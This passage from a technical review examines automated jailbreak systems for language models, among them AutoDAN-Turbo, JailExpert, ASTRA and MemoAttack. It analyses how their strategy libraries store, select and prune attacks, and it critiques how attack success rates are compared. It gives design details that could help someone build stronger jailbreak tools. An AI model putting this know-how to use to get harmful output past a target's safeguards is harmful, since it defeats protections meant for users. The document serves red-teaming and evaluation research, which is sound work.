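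For the tests across models, Liu and colleagues built a small library of 21 strategies using Llama 2 7B, then froze it and tried it with other attacker models and targets. The table compares two attacker models that used this borrowed library with Gemma 7B using its own:

| Target | Llama 2 7B, borrowed library | Gemma 7B, borrowed library | Gemma 7B, own library |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.5% | 33.0% | 36.6% |
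| Llama 2 70B | 33.4% | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.2% | 50.6% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 41.3% | 56.8% | 63.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 48.0% | 62.2% | 66.3% |

The strategies remain usable with other models. But on every target, changing the attacker model made a bigger difference than giving Gemma its own library, even though that library was much larger than the borrowed one (73 strategies where the paper gives a count). Letting the program add strategies to the borrowed library raised success rates by at most 4.9 points.

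These results don't show how much the library contributes to the success rate, because they don't include a run with the same attacker model and budget but an empty library. If Gemma could succeed on 50% of the requests against Llama 3 8B without any strategies, the borrowed library would have added almost nothing. The low number of queries per success suggests that the library helps, but PAIR and TAP differ from AutoDAN-Turbo in other ways too.

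### What later systems store

Later papers changed what goes into the library. *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) introduced JailExpert, which counts successes and failures. *ASTRA* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) stores lessons from failed attempts as well as successful ones. *Experience-Driven Multi-Agent Optimization* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents EMJO, which shares a bank of successful prompts and strategies among several agents. *STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates new strategies by recombining old ones. Despite the similar author names, ASTRA and STAR do not come from the team that made AutoDAN-Turbo.

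| System | What it stores | How the store changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | A strategy, an example prompt and one gain in score | The program adds new strategies |
| JailExpert | A way of rewriting requests, an example, and counts of successes and failures | The program adds successful attacks and updates the counts |
| ASTRA | A strategy, a suggestion for improvement or a warning | The program adds an entry after each attempt |
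| EMJO | Successful prompts and reusable strategy patterns | The program adds successes across attempts and tasks |
| STAR | Existing strategies, represented by a model's internal activations | The program creates strategies from components of old ones |

### JailExpert: counting successes and failures

JailExpert doesn't discover strategies itself. Wang and colleagues filled its store with successful attacks by four existing methods, including GPTFuzzer, on requests from JailbreakBench. This gave between 163 and 328 entries for each of seven target models. An entry is

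$$e = (I, J, A, s, f),$$

where $I$ is the original request and $J$ is the finished prompt. $A$ is the way of turning one into the other, consisting of a rewriting method and a template, and $s$ and $f$ are the numbers of successes and failures.

To group similar attacks, JailExpert subtracts the embedding of the request from the embedding of the prompt:

$$\Delta = \Phi(J) - \Phi(I).$$

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers. One attack turns a request at $(1,0)$ into a prompt at $(4,2)$, and another turns a request at $(0,3)$ into a prompt at $(3,5)$. The requests are about different subjects, but subtracting the request from the prompt gives $(3,2)$ both times, so the attacks belong in the same group.

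For a new goal, JailExpert applies the most common and successful rewriting method from each group. It starts with the group where the resulting change in meaning is closest to the group's average. If that prompt fails, it tries a similar entry with a good record from the same group. Each attempt adds one to the success or failure count of every entry in the group that uses the same rewriting method. Unlike in AutoDAN-Turbo, a strategy's record can therefore get worse.

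Wang and colleagues tested JailExpert on 110 requests from AdvBench and the StrongREJECT benchmark. Its average success rate was 90%, compared with 73% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 66% for both GPTFuzzer and ReNeLLM, another of the four source methods. The preprint reports an average increase of 17%, which is the lead over AutoDAN-Turbo in percentage points. The abstract published at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, reports 24%, which matches the percentage-point lead over GPTFuzzer and ReNeLLM.

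Much of the high success rate may come from combining four attacks. Against Llama 2 7B, these attacks succeeded on 71%, 54%, 43% and 36% of requests. If their successes were independent, at least one of the four would work on

$$1 - 0.29 \times 0.46 \times 0.57 \times 0.64 \approx 95\%$$

of requests, close to JailExpert's 97%. The true figure is probably lower because hard requests tend to resist all four. JailExpert's clearer advantage is that it needed only about 3.5 queries per goal on this target, far fewer than running all four attacks would take. That number doesn't include the queries that the four attacks used to fill the store.

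When Wang and colleagues removed the stored experience from JailExpert, its success rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell by more than 60 points, the largest drop in their tests. This is unsurprising because JailExpert gets all its rewriting methods from the store. Switching off the updates during the attack made a noticeable difference only when the query budget was small. The updated counts seem to help JailExpert find a working method sooner, but with more queries it can try the other groups anyway.

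The store also works on targets it wasn't built for. With entries collected only from attacks on GPT-4 Turbo, JailExpert succeeded on 99% of requests against Llama 2 13B, compared with 91% when it used entries from attacks on Llama 2 13B itself. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, it succeeded on 89% with the GPT-4 Turbo entries and 96% with entries from attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### ASTRA: keeping failures as warnings

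ASTRA, presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, extracts a strategy from every attempt and sorts it into one of three tiers by score. Strategies that score 10 are "effective", and the program stores them with instructions for reuse. Those that score above 5 but below 10 are "promising", and the program records what held them back and how to improve them. Those that score 5 or below are "ineffective", and the program keeps them as warnings.

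The program indexes each entry by an embedding of the harmful request, so it can retrieve strategies before the first attempt on a goal. AutoDAN-Turbo instead uses an embedding of the target's reply. The attacker model gets the three closest entries from each tier, nine in all.

Liu, Chen and colleagues tested ASTRA on HarmBench, starting with an empty library and allowing 10 queries per goal. GPT-4o judged the responses, and only a score of 10 counted as success. ASTRA's success rate averaged 80.6% across eight targets from 2024 and 2025, compared with 60.0% for the next-best method. ASTRA's rate ranged from 98.5% against Gemini 2.0 Flash to 36.0% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

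The library grows quickly. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ASTRA succeeded on 144 of the 400 goals with an average of 4.4 queries and used all 10 queries on the other 256, for a total of about 3,200 attempts. If each attempt adds an entry, fewer than 5% of the entries are in the effective tier. A single score permanently determines each entry's tier. If the same idea scores 10 on one goal and 3 on a similar one, the attacker model may receive it both as a recommendation and as a warning.

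ASTRA has the most informative ablation of these systems, meaning a test in which researchers remove one part at a time. The averages below are for five of the eight targets:

| Version | Average success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Full system | 71.9% |
| Without the ineffective tier | 65.4% |
| Without the promising tier | 65.3% |
| Pass-or-fail scores only | 62.1% |
| Raw attack logs instead of extracted strategies | 61.7% |
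| Without the effective tier | 58.6% |
| Without any retrieval | 48.5% |

Retrieval added 23.4 points, but some of this gain may not come from experience with other goals. If ASTRA retrieves entries again before each attempt, the closest matches will be entries from earlier attempts on the same goal, and most of the warnings and suggestions will come from those. Removing retrieval could therefore remove ASTRA's memory of those attempts as well as its library.

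The effective tier gives cleaner evidence because the search ends when a goal succeeds, so any effective strategy it retrieves must come from a different goal. Removing that tier lowered the success rate by 13.3 points, with drops on all five targets, which is good evidence that strategies learned on one request help with others. The extracted descriptions also did about 10 points better than the raw logs, so summarizing the logs seems useful even if some of the explanations are wrong.

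### Storing successes or inventing new strategies

EMJO, by Han and colleagues, runs an attacker, an analyzer and a judge in a loop of attacking, evaluating and revising. Its experience bank stores successful prompts and strategy patterns to reuse on later goals. In the best cases, EMJO raised the success rate by 11 percentage points over earlier black-box methods and used 7.9 times fewer queries. These gains are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the bank contributed. Because the bank keeps only successes, the attacker model gets no warning about approaches that have failed. In ASTRA, such warnings accounted for about 6 points.

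*SRTJ* (2026), presented at ICML, learns from both failed and successful attacks. It turns them into rules that the program can combine and refine, without training any model.

Another weakness of libraries is that a model writing new strategies in words tends to produce variations on the old ones. *STAR* addresses this by searching in activation space, where the numbers inside a language model represent each strategy. It finds the principal components of the existing strategies, the directions along which they differ most, and recombines them. A second module then turns the resulting strategy into a prompt. The method is black-box with respect to the target, so the activations presumably come from another model that the attacker controls.

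The paper reports higher success rates and more varied strategies than earlier attacks. Recombining existing strategies can produce mixtures that no one has tried, but like a fixed list, it may miss approaches unlike any of them. Variety is worth measuring separately from success, because a library with 70 named strategies may contain far fewer than 70 distinct ideas, and a developer who blocks one idea could disable many entries at once.

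## Managing attack memory by evidence

Duplicates, lucky successes and stale entries all make a growing strategy library harder to use. Duplicates split the evidence for a strategy. If a strategy has worked in 12 of 20 trials, but the library holds it under four names with five trials each, no single entry has enough trials to show how good the strategy is. Useless strategies can enter the library by luck. If a program tries 100 of them once each, and any prompt has a 5% chance of success regardless of its strategy, about five will enter with a perfect record. Entries go stale when the developer updates the target.

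The clearest measurements of these problems come from ordinary agents, language models that carry out practical tasks and look up their own past work. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three of them in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. An agent that queried hospital records was right 13.0% of the time when it stored everything it did and 16.9% when it kept a fixed set of 100 examples. A driving agent scored 32.5% and 40.5%, and a third agent scored almost the same either way. The agents tended to copy the records they looked up, including the mistakes, and then stored the copies. When they stored only work that matched the correct answer, the first two agents' scores rose to 38.9% and 50.9%.

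MemoAttack, by Zhang and colleagues, applies this kind of selection to jailbreak strategies. It adds a managed memory to the tree search that TAP uses.

### What a memory unit records

MemoAttack calls each entry a memory unit. The program gives the attacker model the unit's name, a description of how the strategy should work and when it applies, and guidance for writing the prompt. It adds up to three earlier prompts from that unit, choosing those most similar to the current goal. The unit also stores its trial record, its current state and the unit it came from, if any, but the program never passes these to the attacker model.

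Before adding a unit, the program looks for duplicates. It treats two units as the same if they share a name or if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is at least 0.92, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. If the existing unit is in use or on trial, the program keeps it and adds new evidence to its record. If the program has already dropped the matching unit, it may create a new unit linked to the old one. This allows an old idea to be tried again, but it also lets a bad idea return with an empty record.

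*Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter rule for ordinary agents. Its system, TrackRL, rejects any new strategy that closely resembles one it has removed as harmful.

A threshold of 0.92 merges only close copies. Zhang and colleagues published statistics from a log of MemoAttack's run on Qwen3.5, covering 232 goals and 730 units with a trial record. One family of 167 related units accounted for 169 of the 294 successes credited to units, or 57%. A developer who found a defense against whatever that family has in common might prevent more than half of these successes, even though the number of units in use makes the memory look varied.

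### Reuse, mutation and invention

For each attempt, the program reuses a unit, mutates one or invents a new one. To mutate a unit, a language model writes a variation on it or combines it with another. The three options have base scores of 1.00, 0.85 and 0.80, which a softmax function turns into probabilities of about 37%, 32% and 31%. The program adds bonuses to these scores when it has few active units, when the current prompt scores low or when recent attempts have made no progress.

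In the log, the program chose reuse 29% of the time, mutation 36% and invention 35%. Reuse led directly to success in 28% of the attempts that used it, mutation in 14% and invention in 10%. These rates don't show that reuse is the best choice, because the program adjusts its choices according to how the search is going. If it invents more often when it is stuck, invention gets the harder cases.

A mutated unit has no trials of its own, but its parent's record is some evidence of how well it will do. MemoAttack therefore keeps two records for the mutated unit. The first, which determines whether the unit stays in memory, starts empty. The second, which determines how often the program picks the unit, starts with a fraction of the parent's successes and failures. If that fraction were a quarter, for example, and the parent had eight successes and four failures, the second record would start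 with two successes and one failure.

### Four states

Each unit is in one of four states:

| State | How a unit gets there | What the program does with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate | It is new, from mutation or invention | Gives it occasional trials |
| Active | It came from the warm-up or did well as a candidate | Uses it regularly and mutates it |
| Retired | Later evidence no longer supports regular use | Tries it rarely and may reactivate it |
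| Eliminated | It did badly as a candidate | Stops using it and deletes it to free space |

The log contains 732 new units. The program promoted 80 candidates to active use, eliminated 354 and retired 42 units. These three kinds of change add up to 476, the total number of state changes in the log, so the program apparently never reactivated a retired unit.

The program also deleted 602 units to stay within its storage limit. Even if these included every eliminated and retired unit, at least 206 had been neither eliminated nor retired. The program therefore seems to have deleted many units before the evidence had settled whether to keep them, although Zhang and colleagues describe the memory as governed by evidence rather than by simple deletion under a cap.

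There was little evidence in any case, since the 730 units averaged about two uses each and 534 had only one. A strategy that works 40% of the time has a 36% chance of failing its first two trials, so a program that judges strategies on two trials will often drop good ones. TrackRL therefore protects every new strategy from deletion until it has been compared a minimum number of times. The library may exceed its size limit when the only alternative is to delete protected strategies.

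Rules like these have helped ordinary agents a little. Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, tested the rules one at a time on agents that improve machine-learning programs over 50 or 100 rounds. Deleting lessons that the agent had not used for five rounds improved scores by an average of 4.1% compared with keeping every lesson. Turning proven lessons into permanent rules improved scores by 3.0%, and merging similar lessons improved them by 2.2%.

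Deleting entries for poor results, as MemoAttack does, carries the additional risk of acting on the judge's mistakes. Xiong and colleagues deleted records that had led to bad results when an agent looked them up. Deletion raised the three agents' scores by 0.9 to 4.3 percentage points when the researchers judged results against the correct answers. When a language model judged the results instead, one agent's score rose by 0.7 points and the others' fell by 3.0 and 7.6 points. MemoAttack also relies on a language-model judge. The judge's scores agreed closely with those of experts on the Kimi replies the experts checked, but nobody has measured how its remaining errors affect which units MemoAttack deletes.

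### Thompson sampling

If the program always reuses or mutates the unit with the best average, a few early successes can make it keep choosing a worse unit. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three options that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The program doesn't know these rates and starts with an estimate of 50% for each. If it tries the worst option first and succeeds twice, that option's estimate rises above 50% while the other two stay at 50%, so the program may keep choosing the worst option forever.

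Thompson sampling avoids this by taking into account how uncertain each estimate is. It represents what the program knows about an option's success rate as a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A new option starts at Beta(1,1), which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each success adds 1 to $\alpha$ and each failure adds 1 to $\beta$. The average of the distribution is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and the distribution narrows as trials accumulate. To choose an option, the program does the following:

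1. It draws one random rate from each option's distribution.
2. It uses the option with the highest draw.
3. It adds the result to that option's record.

Suppose unit A has had eight successes and two failures, which gives Beta(9,3) and an average of 0.75. Unit B is newer, with one success and one failure, which gives Beta(2,2) and an average of 0.50. A program that went by averages would always choose A. Under Thompson sampling, B gets its turn whenever its draw is higher. The chance that a draw from Beta(2,2) falls below $x$ is $3x^2-2x^3$, so if $X$ is the draw for A, the chance that B's draw is higher is

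$$1-\mathbb{E}\,[3X^2-2X^3] = 1-(3\times 0.5769-2\times 0.4533)\approx 17.6\%.$$

B therefore gets about one trial in six. If it fails its next three trials, its record becomes Beta(2,5) and its chance of being tried drops to 1.8%. If it succeeds in all three, its record becomes Beta(5,2) and that chance rises to 45%.

The method also stops trying options that are clearly worse. In another example from Russo and colleagues, one option has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, another in 400 of 1,000 and a third in 2 of 5. The program picks them about 82%, 0% and 18% of the time. The second and third have the same success rate so far, but only the third, with just five trials, still has a realistic chance of being the best.

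### Two records for each unit

MemoAttack keeps two Beta distributions for each unit. One tracks how often the unit makes progress, meaning that it moves the judge's score toward success, and the other tracks how often it achieves the goal. The reasoning is that some strategies get past a refusal without producing a full answer, while others help only once the target has begun to cooperate. The program draws a value from each distribution and adds them with fixed weights:

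$$U = 0.55\,\tilde\theta_{\text{progress}} + 0.45\,\tilde\theta_{\text{success}}.$$

If a unit's draws are 0.70 for progress and 0.30 for success, then $U = 0.385 + 0.135 = 0.52$. A unit with draws of 0.40 and 0.60 gets 0.49, so it ranks slightly lower despite its higher success draw.

In practice, the two records may often be nearly the same. The most successful unit in the log was used 73 times, with 48 uses counted as progress and 48 as success. The next has 32 counted as progress and 33 as success. The counts differ more for invented units, which total 74 for progress and 59 for success. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a version with a single record, so it is unclear whether having two improves the search.

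The program then adjusts $U$. Units score higher if they resemble the current goal, have done well recently or are still new. They score lower if the program has just used them or uses them very often, and retired units get a further penalty. The top-ranked units go to the attacker model, which can use one or combine them. Because of these adjustments, unit B's chance of selection in MemoAttack would not be exactly 17.6%.

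Standard Thompson sampling also assumes that each option's success rate stays fixed, but a strategy's rate can change when the developer updates the target. Suppose a unit has 40 successes and 10 failures, or Beta(41,11), and an update makes it useless. Its estimated success rate falls below one half only after 31 failures in a row. TrackRL gives older evidence less weight. If each new trial reduced the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, 14 failures would be enough. MemoAttack's bonus for recent success and its retirement rule may also reduce the use of such a unit sooner, but the reported experiments didn't include an update to a target, so they don't test how well the memory works when its entries are out of date.

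### Warm-up and the progress measure

MemoAttack starts with no memory units, so it first runs a warm-up tree search on requests from a pool of 100 that are excluded from the evaluation. The attacker model sees examples of earlier rewrites that helped, but no named strategies. The warm-up ends after 50 successful goals, and a language model then turns the useful rewrites into the first memory units.

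To decide which rewrites were useful, the program puts the judge's scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculates

$$\text{progress} = \frac{\text{new score}-\text{old score}}{1-\text{old score}}.$$

A rewrite's progress is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that it covered. A rewrite that raises the score from 0.4 to 0.7 has a progress of $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$. The program keeps a rewrite if its progress is at least 0.15 and the search later achieved that goal.

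AutoDAN-Turbo used raw score gains, which rank a move from 1 to 7 above one from 7 to 10. MemoAttack's measure reverses that order because it uses the share of the remaining distance covered, which is two thirds for the first move and all of it for the second. The disadvantage is that small judging errors matter more near the top of the 1-to-10 scale. A one-point error from 1 to 2 counts as progress of 0.11, which is below the threshold, while the same error from 8 to 9 counts as 0.5.

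The warm-up also inflates the first units' success records. The program discards rewrites that didn't help and everything from failed goals, then replays the rest as evidence for the new units. Their distributions start with almost no evidence, at Beta(0.001, 0.001), so a unit with three retained rewrites would begin at Beta(3.001, 0.001) for progress, with an average close to 100%. One real failure would lower that to 75%, so the error shrinks as the unit is used.

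It may not fade completely, however. The log has 1,366 selections and 230 successes, but the units' records add up to 65 more uses (1,431) and 64 more successes (294). Replayed warm-up evidence would fit this pattern well. Crediting two units for the same attempt could also produce some extra uses, but more of them would be failures, since only 17% of selections succeeded. If warm-up evidence was replayed, the units from the warm-up succeeded in about 15 of 73 uses on the logged goals (21%), not the 79 of 138 (57%) in their records.

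### What each part contributes

Zhang and colleagues removed one part of MemoAttack at a time and attacked Qwen3.5 again, using the same 150 AdvBench goals. Every version could make up to 80 attempts per goal. The last column counts a failed goal as 80 attempts:

| Version | ASR | Goals achieved | Attempts per success | Attempts per goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 93.33% | 140 | 12.06 | 16.59 |
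| No mutation or invention | 86.00% | 129 | 19.50 | 27.97 |
| No lifecycle | 82.00% | 123 | 21.22 | 31.80 |
| Random selection from memory | 78.67% | 118 | 25.97 | 37.49 |
| No memory | 72.00% | 108 | 25.44 | 40.72 |

Without memory, the search achieved 72% of the goals, so the tree search and the attacker model account for most of the success rate. Memory added 21 percentage points and halved the number of attempts per success. The full system achieved 34 goals that the version without memory missed, while the reverse happened only twice.

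Random selection is the most informative of these tests. It achieved ten more goals than the version without memory, which could be chance, and needed about as many attempts per success (25.97 against 25.44). A stock of strategies made the search no faster when the program picked from it at random. The averages cover slightly different sets of goals, and random selection's extra goals may have been hard ones, but even across all goals it saved only about three attempts per goal.

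This shows that selection matters, but it doesn't show that Thompson sampling is the reason, because random selection removed both the trial records and the adjustments for the current situation at once. Zhang and colleagues didn't test picking the unit most similar to the goal or the one with the best average, and either rule might recover much of the loss.

MemoAttack achieved 129 goals with only the units from the warm-up, and 123 when it could add new units but had no lifecycle rules to sort them. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it fits what Xiong and colleagues found with agents that stored everything. New strategies raised the success rate above that of the fixed set only when the program also removed weak ones.

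The full system's lead over the other versions is widest early in the search. After 20 attempts per goal (the first two levels of a tree with four branches per node), the full system had achieved 90% of the goals, compared with 50% for the version with no new units and 21% for the version without memory. By its last attempt, the version without memory had narrowed the gap from 69 points to 21. An evaluator with a small query budget would therefore benefit much more from memory than the final success rates suggest.

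### The long run and the cost of the warm-up

If experience helps, later goals should take fewer attempts. Zhang and colleagues ran MemoAttack on 400 goals in sequence against Qwen3.5. The average number of attempts per goal fell from 19.74 over the first 50 goals to 10.92 over the last 50. Their cumulative totals show when this happened:

| Goals | Attempts | Average per goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
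| 1–50 | 987 | 19.74 |
| 51–100 | 864 | 17.28 |
| 101–200 | 1,610 | 16.10 |
| 201–400 | 2,203 | 11.02 |

The improvement was slow at first, and the largest drop came after the 200th goal. If each failure counts as 80 attempts, a few failures can change a 50-goal average a lot. Replacing six or seven failures with typical successes would explain the whole fall from 19.74 to 10.92. The averages for the two halves of the run, 17.31 and 11.02, are better evidence of improvement because each covers 200 goals.

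Zhang and colleagues ran no control, though. To separate learning from the effect of easier later goals, they would have needed to attack the same 400 goals in the same order without memory, or with the memory frozen after the warm-up. They shuffled the goals beforehand, so the two halves probably don't differ much in difficulty. But AdvBench contains many near-duplicate requests, so some of the improvement on later goals may come from having already achieved almost the same goal.

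The warm-up took 1,145 attempts. This was more than half of all the attempts made by the end of the first 50 goals, but only 17% by the end of the 400. To estimate when it pays for itself, one can divide its cost by the attempts that memory saves on each goal:

$$\frac{1{,}145}{40.72-16.59}\approx 47\text{ goals}.$$

This estimate assumes that the saving is the same from the first goal on. The first 50 goals of the long run averaged 19.74 attempts, which puts the break-even point at about 55 goals. The estimate also follows the convention of counting a failed goal as 80 attempts, but MemoAttack's search starts from a single prompt, so its tree has room for only 68. Counting each failure as 68 reduces the saving, because the version without memory fails more often, and puts the break-even point at about 53 goals.

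The estimate also assumes that every attempt costs the same, and it ignores other costs. MemoAttack makes an extra call to a language model whenever it mutates or invents a unit, which it did in 71% of the logged selections. These calls don't go to the target, but someone who pays for every model call would need more goals to break even.

The warm-up's 1,145 attempts are surprisingly few, given that it had no memory units. They produced 50 successes, or one for every 23 attempts. The version without memory made about 6,100 attempts for 108 successes, or one for every 57. The warm-up's goals may have been easier. Its total may also leave out attempts on failed goals. If it does, and the warm-up failed as often as the version without memory, the full total would be about 2,700 attempts and the break-even point about 112 goals.

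The third possibility is that much of the benefit already came from the examples of earlier rewrites, which the attacker model did see during the warm-up. Testing MemoAttack with those examples but without the named units and their records would show how much the units and records add.

All of these estimates understate the warm-up's value to a tester who wants to attack the warm-up goals anyway, because those attacks are then useful in themselves.

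### Which unit deserves the credit

All of MemoAttack's records depend on knowing which units each attempt used. The attacker model lists these alongside each new prompt, but it may list a unit that had no real influence on the prompt or leave out one that did. Zhang and colleagues don't report checking these lists against the prompts.

Even with accurate lists, credit can go to the wrong unit. Suppose unit A works 40% of the time and unit B does nothing, but the attacker model often combines them. After ten joint attempts, both may have four successes and six failures. Zhu and colleagues call this free-riding. They also note that a strategy the program tries mostly on easy tasks will look better than one it tries on hard tasks. In both cases, the program has no record of what would have happened without the strategy.

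TrackRL closes this gap with small randomized experiments. It runs each task several times while training an agent, so it gives each selected strategy to a random share of those runs and withholds it from the rest. If three of four runs succeed with a strategy and one of four succeeds without it, the estimated benefit is $0.75-0.25=0.50$. One comparison is very noisy, so TrackRL combines many and removes a strategy as harmful only when even an optimistic estimate of its benefit is below zero. Agents trained this way did better than agents trained with earlier strategy libraries, although these results are for household and app tasks.

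MemoAttack could do something similar without extra attempts. It already writes four revisions of each prompt it keeps, so it could offer a unit for two of them, chosen at random, and withhold it from the other two. All four would start from the same prompt and goal, which removes differences in difficulty. The drawback is that the program would sometimes withhold its best strategy.

Models also vary in how much they use their memory. In the experiments by Tam and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b chose between 6.4 and 7.1 stored lessons per attempt, while the newer gpt-6-sol chose about 0.5. A managed memory would collect evidence more slowly, and probably help less, when the attacker model chooses few of its lessons.

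### Transfer, settings and goal order

Zhang and colleagues evaluated each target separately and list transfer between targets as an open question. Among other systems, JailExpert's stored attacks worked well on new targets, while TrailBlazer's learned policy transferred well to one new target and hardly at all to another. A managed memory could in principle adjust faster than either, because failures on the new target would lower a unit's record. But if the program carried the old record over unchanged, it would keep choosing units with a long history of success for some time.

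The design also has many settings, including the weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the duplicate threshold of 0.92, the progress threshold of 0.15, the size of the memory and the weights of seven adjustments for the current situation. Zhang and colleagues fixed these values before the main experiments, so they didn't tune them on the evaluation goals. They also didn't test other values, citing the cost. If performance depends heavily on a few of these settings, someone who builds a similar memory for a different target could get much weaker results.

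Zhang and colleagues also ran every version with the goals in the same order. Since each result in a system with memory depends on earlier goals, one run on 150 goals contains less independent information than 150 separate searches. Their significance tests treat each goal as an independent comparison, so they probably overstate the certainty. This is unlikely to reverse the large gap between the full system and the version without memory. Smaller gaps, such as the 11 goals between the full system and the version with no new units, need to be checked with repeated runs that put the goals in different orders.

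## Which methods succeed more often, and at what cost

Two success rates can be compared only if they measure the same quantity with about the same errors. Chouldechova and colleagues call the first condition conceptual coherence. It requires the two evaluations to match on what counts as success, what kinds of request the goals represent, what the attacker can see and do, and how many tries each goal gets. The second condition is measurement validity, which fails if many of the goals are harmless or if the judge makes more mistakes on one attack than on the other.

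They liken a failure of the first condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Enrolling more patients wouldn't make the comparison valid, because the two numbers would still measure different things.

Their main example is the earlier comparison of 89% against 31%, in which Generation Exploitation had 392 replies per goal and GCG had one. Generation Exploitation did not change the request, but generated eight replies under each of 49 sampling settings. GCG spent 500 steps improving its suffix, and only the reply to the final prompt counted. If 1% of replies achieved a goal, that goal would count as achieved 98% of the time under the first procedure and 1% under the second.

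Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would score GCG on 392 of the 500 prompts it generated during its search. GCG might still lose that comparison, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

### How settings change a ranking

Nguyen and colleagues produced a reversal of this kind on purpose. One of their eight attacks, called rewriting, has the target model itself rephrase a request over several rounds. They compared it with DeepInception on 50 AdvBench goals against Vicuna, first with the settings from their main benchmark and then with at most five replies per goal for each attack:

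| Settings | DeepInception | Rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 32% (one reply) | 64% (five streams, up to 25 replies) |
| Revised | 66% (five replies) | 16% (one stream, up to five replies) |

Rewriting led by 32 points and then trailed by 50. The revision cut both the number of streams and the number of replies, so the experiment can't separate their effects. If one stream succeeds on 16% of goals, the formula for repeated tries predicts about 58% for five independent streams, close to the original 64%. Rewriting's first lead may therefore have come mostly from running five streams. The formula is only a rough guide, since it predicts 85% for five DeepInception replies and the experiment gave 66%. Nguyen and colleagues ran each setup once and don't claim that the differences are statistically significant.

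Even a familiar name doesn't guarantee a familiar attack. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that most jailbreak attacks are really families of attacks with adjustable settings. PAIR shows how far apart the members can be:

| Study | PAIR's settings | Most queries per goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chao and colleagues (original) | 30 streams of 3 rounds | 90 |
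| Nguyen and colleagues | 3 streams of 3 rounds | 9 |
| Maple, Kumar and Tapwal | 1 stream of 1 to 3 rounds | 3 |
| He and colleagues | 1 stream of up to 100 rounds | 100 |

The setup in the last row allows slightly more queries than the original, but it may still put PAIR at a disadvantage because PAIR does worse in very long streams.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal ran PAIR on 100 HarmBench requests with each of its three sets of instructions and with one, two or three rounds. Against Mistral 7B, the best of these nine configurations succeeded on 69% of requests and the average was 39.7%. They express the gap as a share of the best result:

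$$\frac{\text{best}-\text{mean}}{\text{best}} = \frac{69-39.7}{69} = 0.425.$$

Much of this gap comes from a difference in budget, measured in rounds. With three rounds each, the three sets of instructions reached 53%, 55% and 69%, and the same measure drops to about 0.14. The choice of instructions still matters, and the best choice depends on the target. Role-playing was by far the most productive approach in PAIR's original tests on Vicuna, but here it was the weakest after three rounds, at 53%, and the appeal to authority was the best, at 69%.

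The three sets also succeeded on different requests, and at least one of them worked on 88% of the requests within three rounds. Running all three takes up to nine queries instead of three, so part of that gain again comes from the extra queries. The 88% is the more useful number for someone defending a model, because the best single set misses 19 requests that the others succeed on.

A paper that tunes its own attack and runs the older ones at a single setting will therefore tend to make its own look better by comparison, even when every attack gets the same number of queries. The baselines also vary between papers in ways that are easy to miss. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) runs TAP with its original ten levels and ten prompts per level, while Zhang and colleagues used five levels and four prompts per level. For AutoDAN-Turbo, *Diagnose Before You Refine* used a fixed library of 55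 strategies that the program had learned from 150 HarmBench requests with Llama 2 7B, whereas the original paper made repeated passes over all 400 requests.

### TAP, GAP, AutoDAN-Turbo and MemoAttack

Zhang and colleagues compared one method from each stage of this history under common conditions. All four used the same attacker model, Qwen3-Coder 480B, and the same judge, Nemotron 3 Super, with at most 80 attempts per goal. They published the comparison twice, first with 50 AdvBench goals per target and later with 150. These are the first version's results, with attempts averaged over successful goals only:

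| Target | Method | Goals achieved | ASR | Mean attempts | Median attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5 | TAP | 24/50 | 48% | 27.71 | 29 |
| | GAP | 43/50 | 86% | 13.09 | 6 |
| | AutoDAN-Turbo | 42/50 | 84% | 17.45 | 14 |
| | MemoAttack | 48/50 | 96% | 4.62 | 3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | TAP | 23/50 | 46% | 28.74 | 28 |
| | GAP | 41/50 | 82% | 11.05 | 9 |
| | AutoDAN-Turbo | 35/50 | 70% | 22.63 | 21 |
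| | MemoAttack | 50/50 | 100% | 7.88 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5 | TAP | 20/50 | 40% | 33.90 | 33 |
| | GAP | 38/50 | 76% | 16.84 | 13 |
| | AutoDAN-Turbo | 41/50 | 82% | 25.90 | 25 |
| | MemoAttack | 49/50 | 98% | 9.65 | 7 |
| All three | TAP | 67/150 | 44.67% | 30.12 | 30.00 |
| | GAP | 122/150 | 81.33% | 13.66 | 9.33 |
| | AutoDAN-Turbo | 118/150 | 78.67% | 21.99 | 20.00 |
| | MemoAttack | 147/150 | 98.00% | 7.39 | 5.67 |

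MemoAttack came first on every target and TAP last. GAP and AutoDAN-Turbo finished four goals apart in total and swapped places on Qwen3.5, so the table doesn't establish which of them is better. (The medians in the last four rows are averages of the three medians above them.)

MemoAttack's lead is widest early in the search. After ten attempts per goal against Kimi K2.5, it had succeeded on 92% of goals, while the best of the other methods had succeeded on 56%. By the end of the search, the gap had shrunk from 36 percentage points to 10. Someone limited to ten attempts per goal would therefore see a much bigger difference between the methods than someone who ran the full search.

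Using the same attacker model and judge for every method removes two common sources of unfairness, but others remain. Zhang and colleagues write that they chose these targets partly because the older attacks often failed on them. This was sensible, since targets that every method can break wouldn't tell the methods apart, but the measured leads may be larger than they would be on a typical model.

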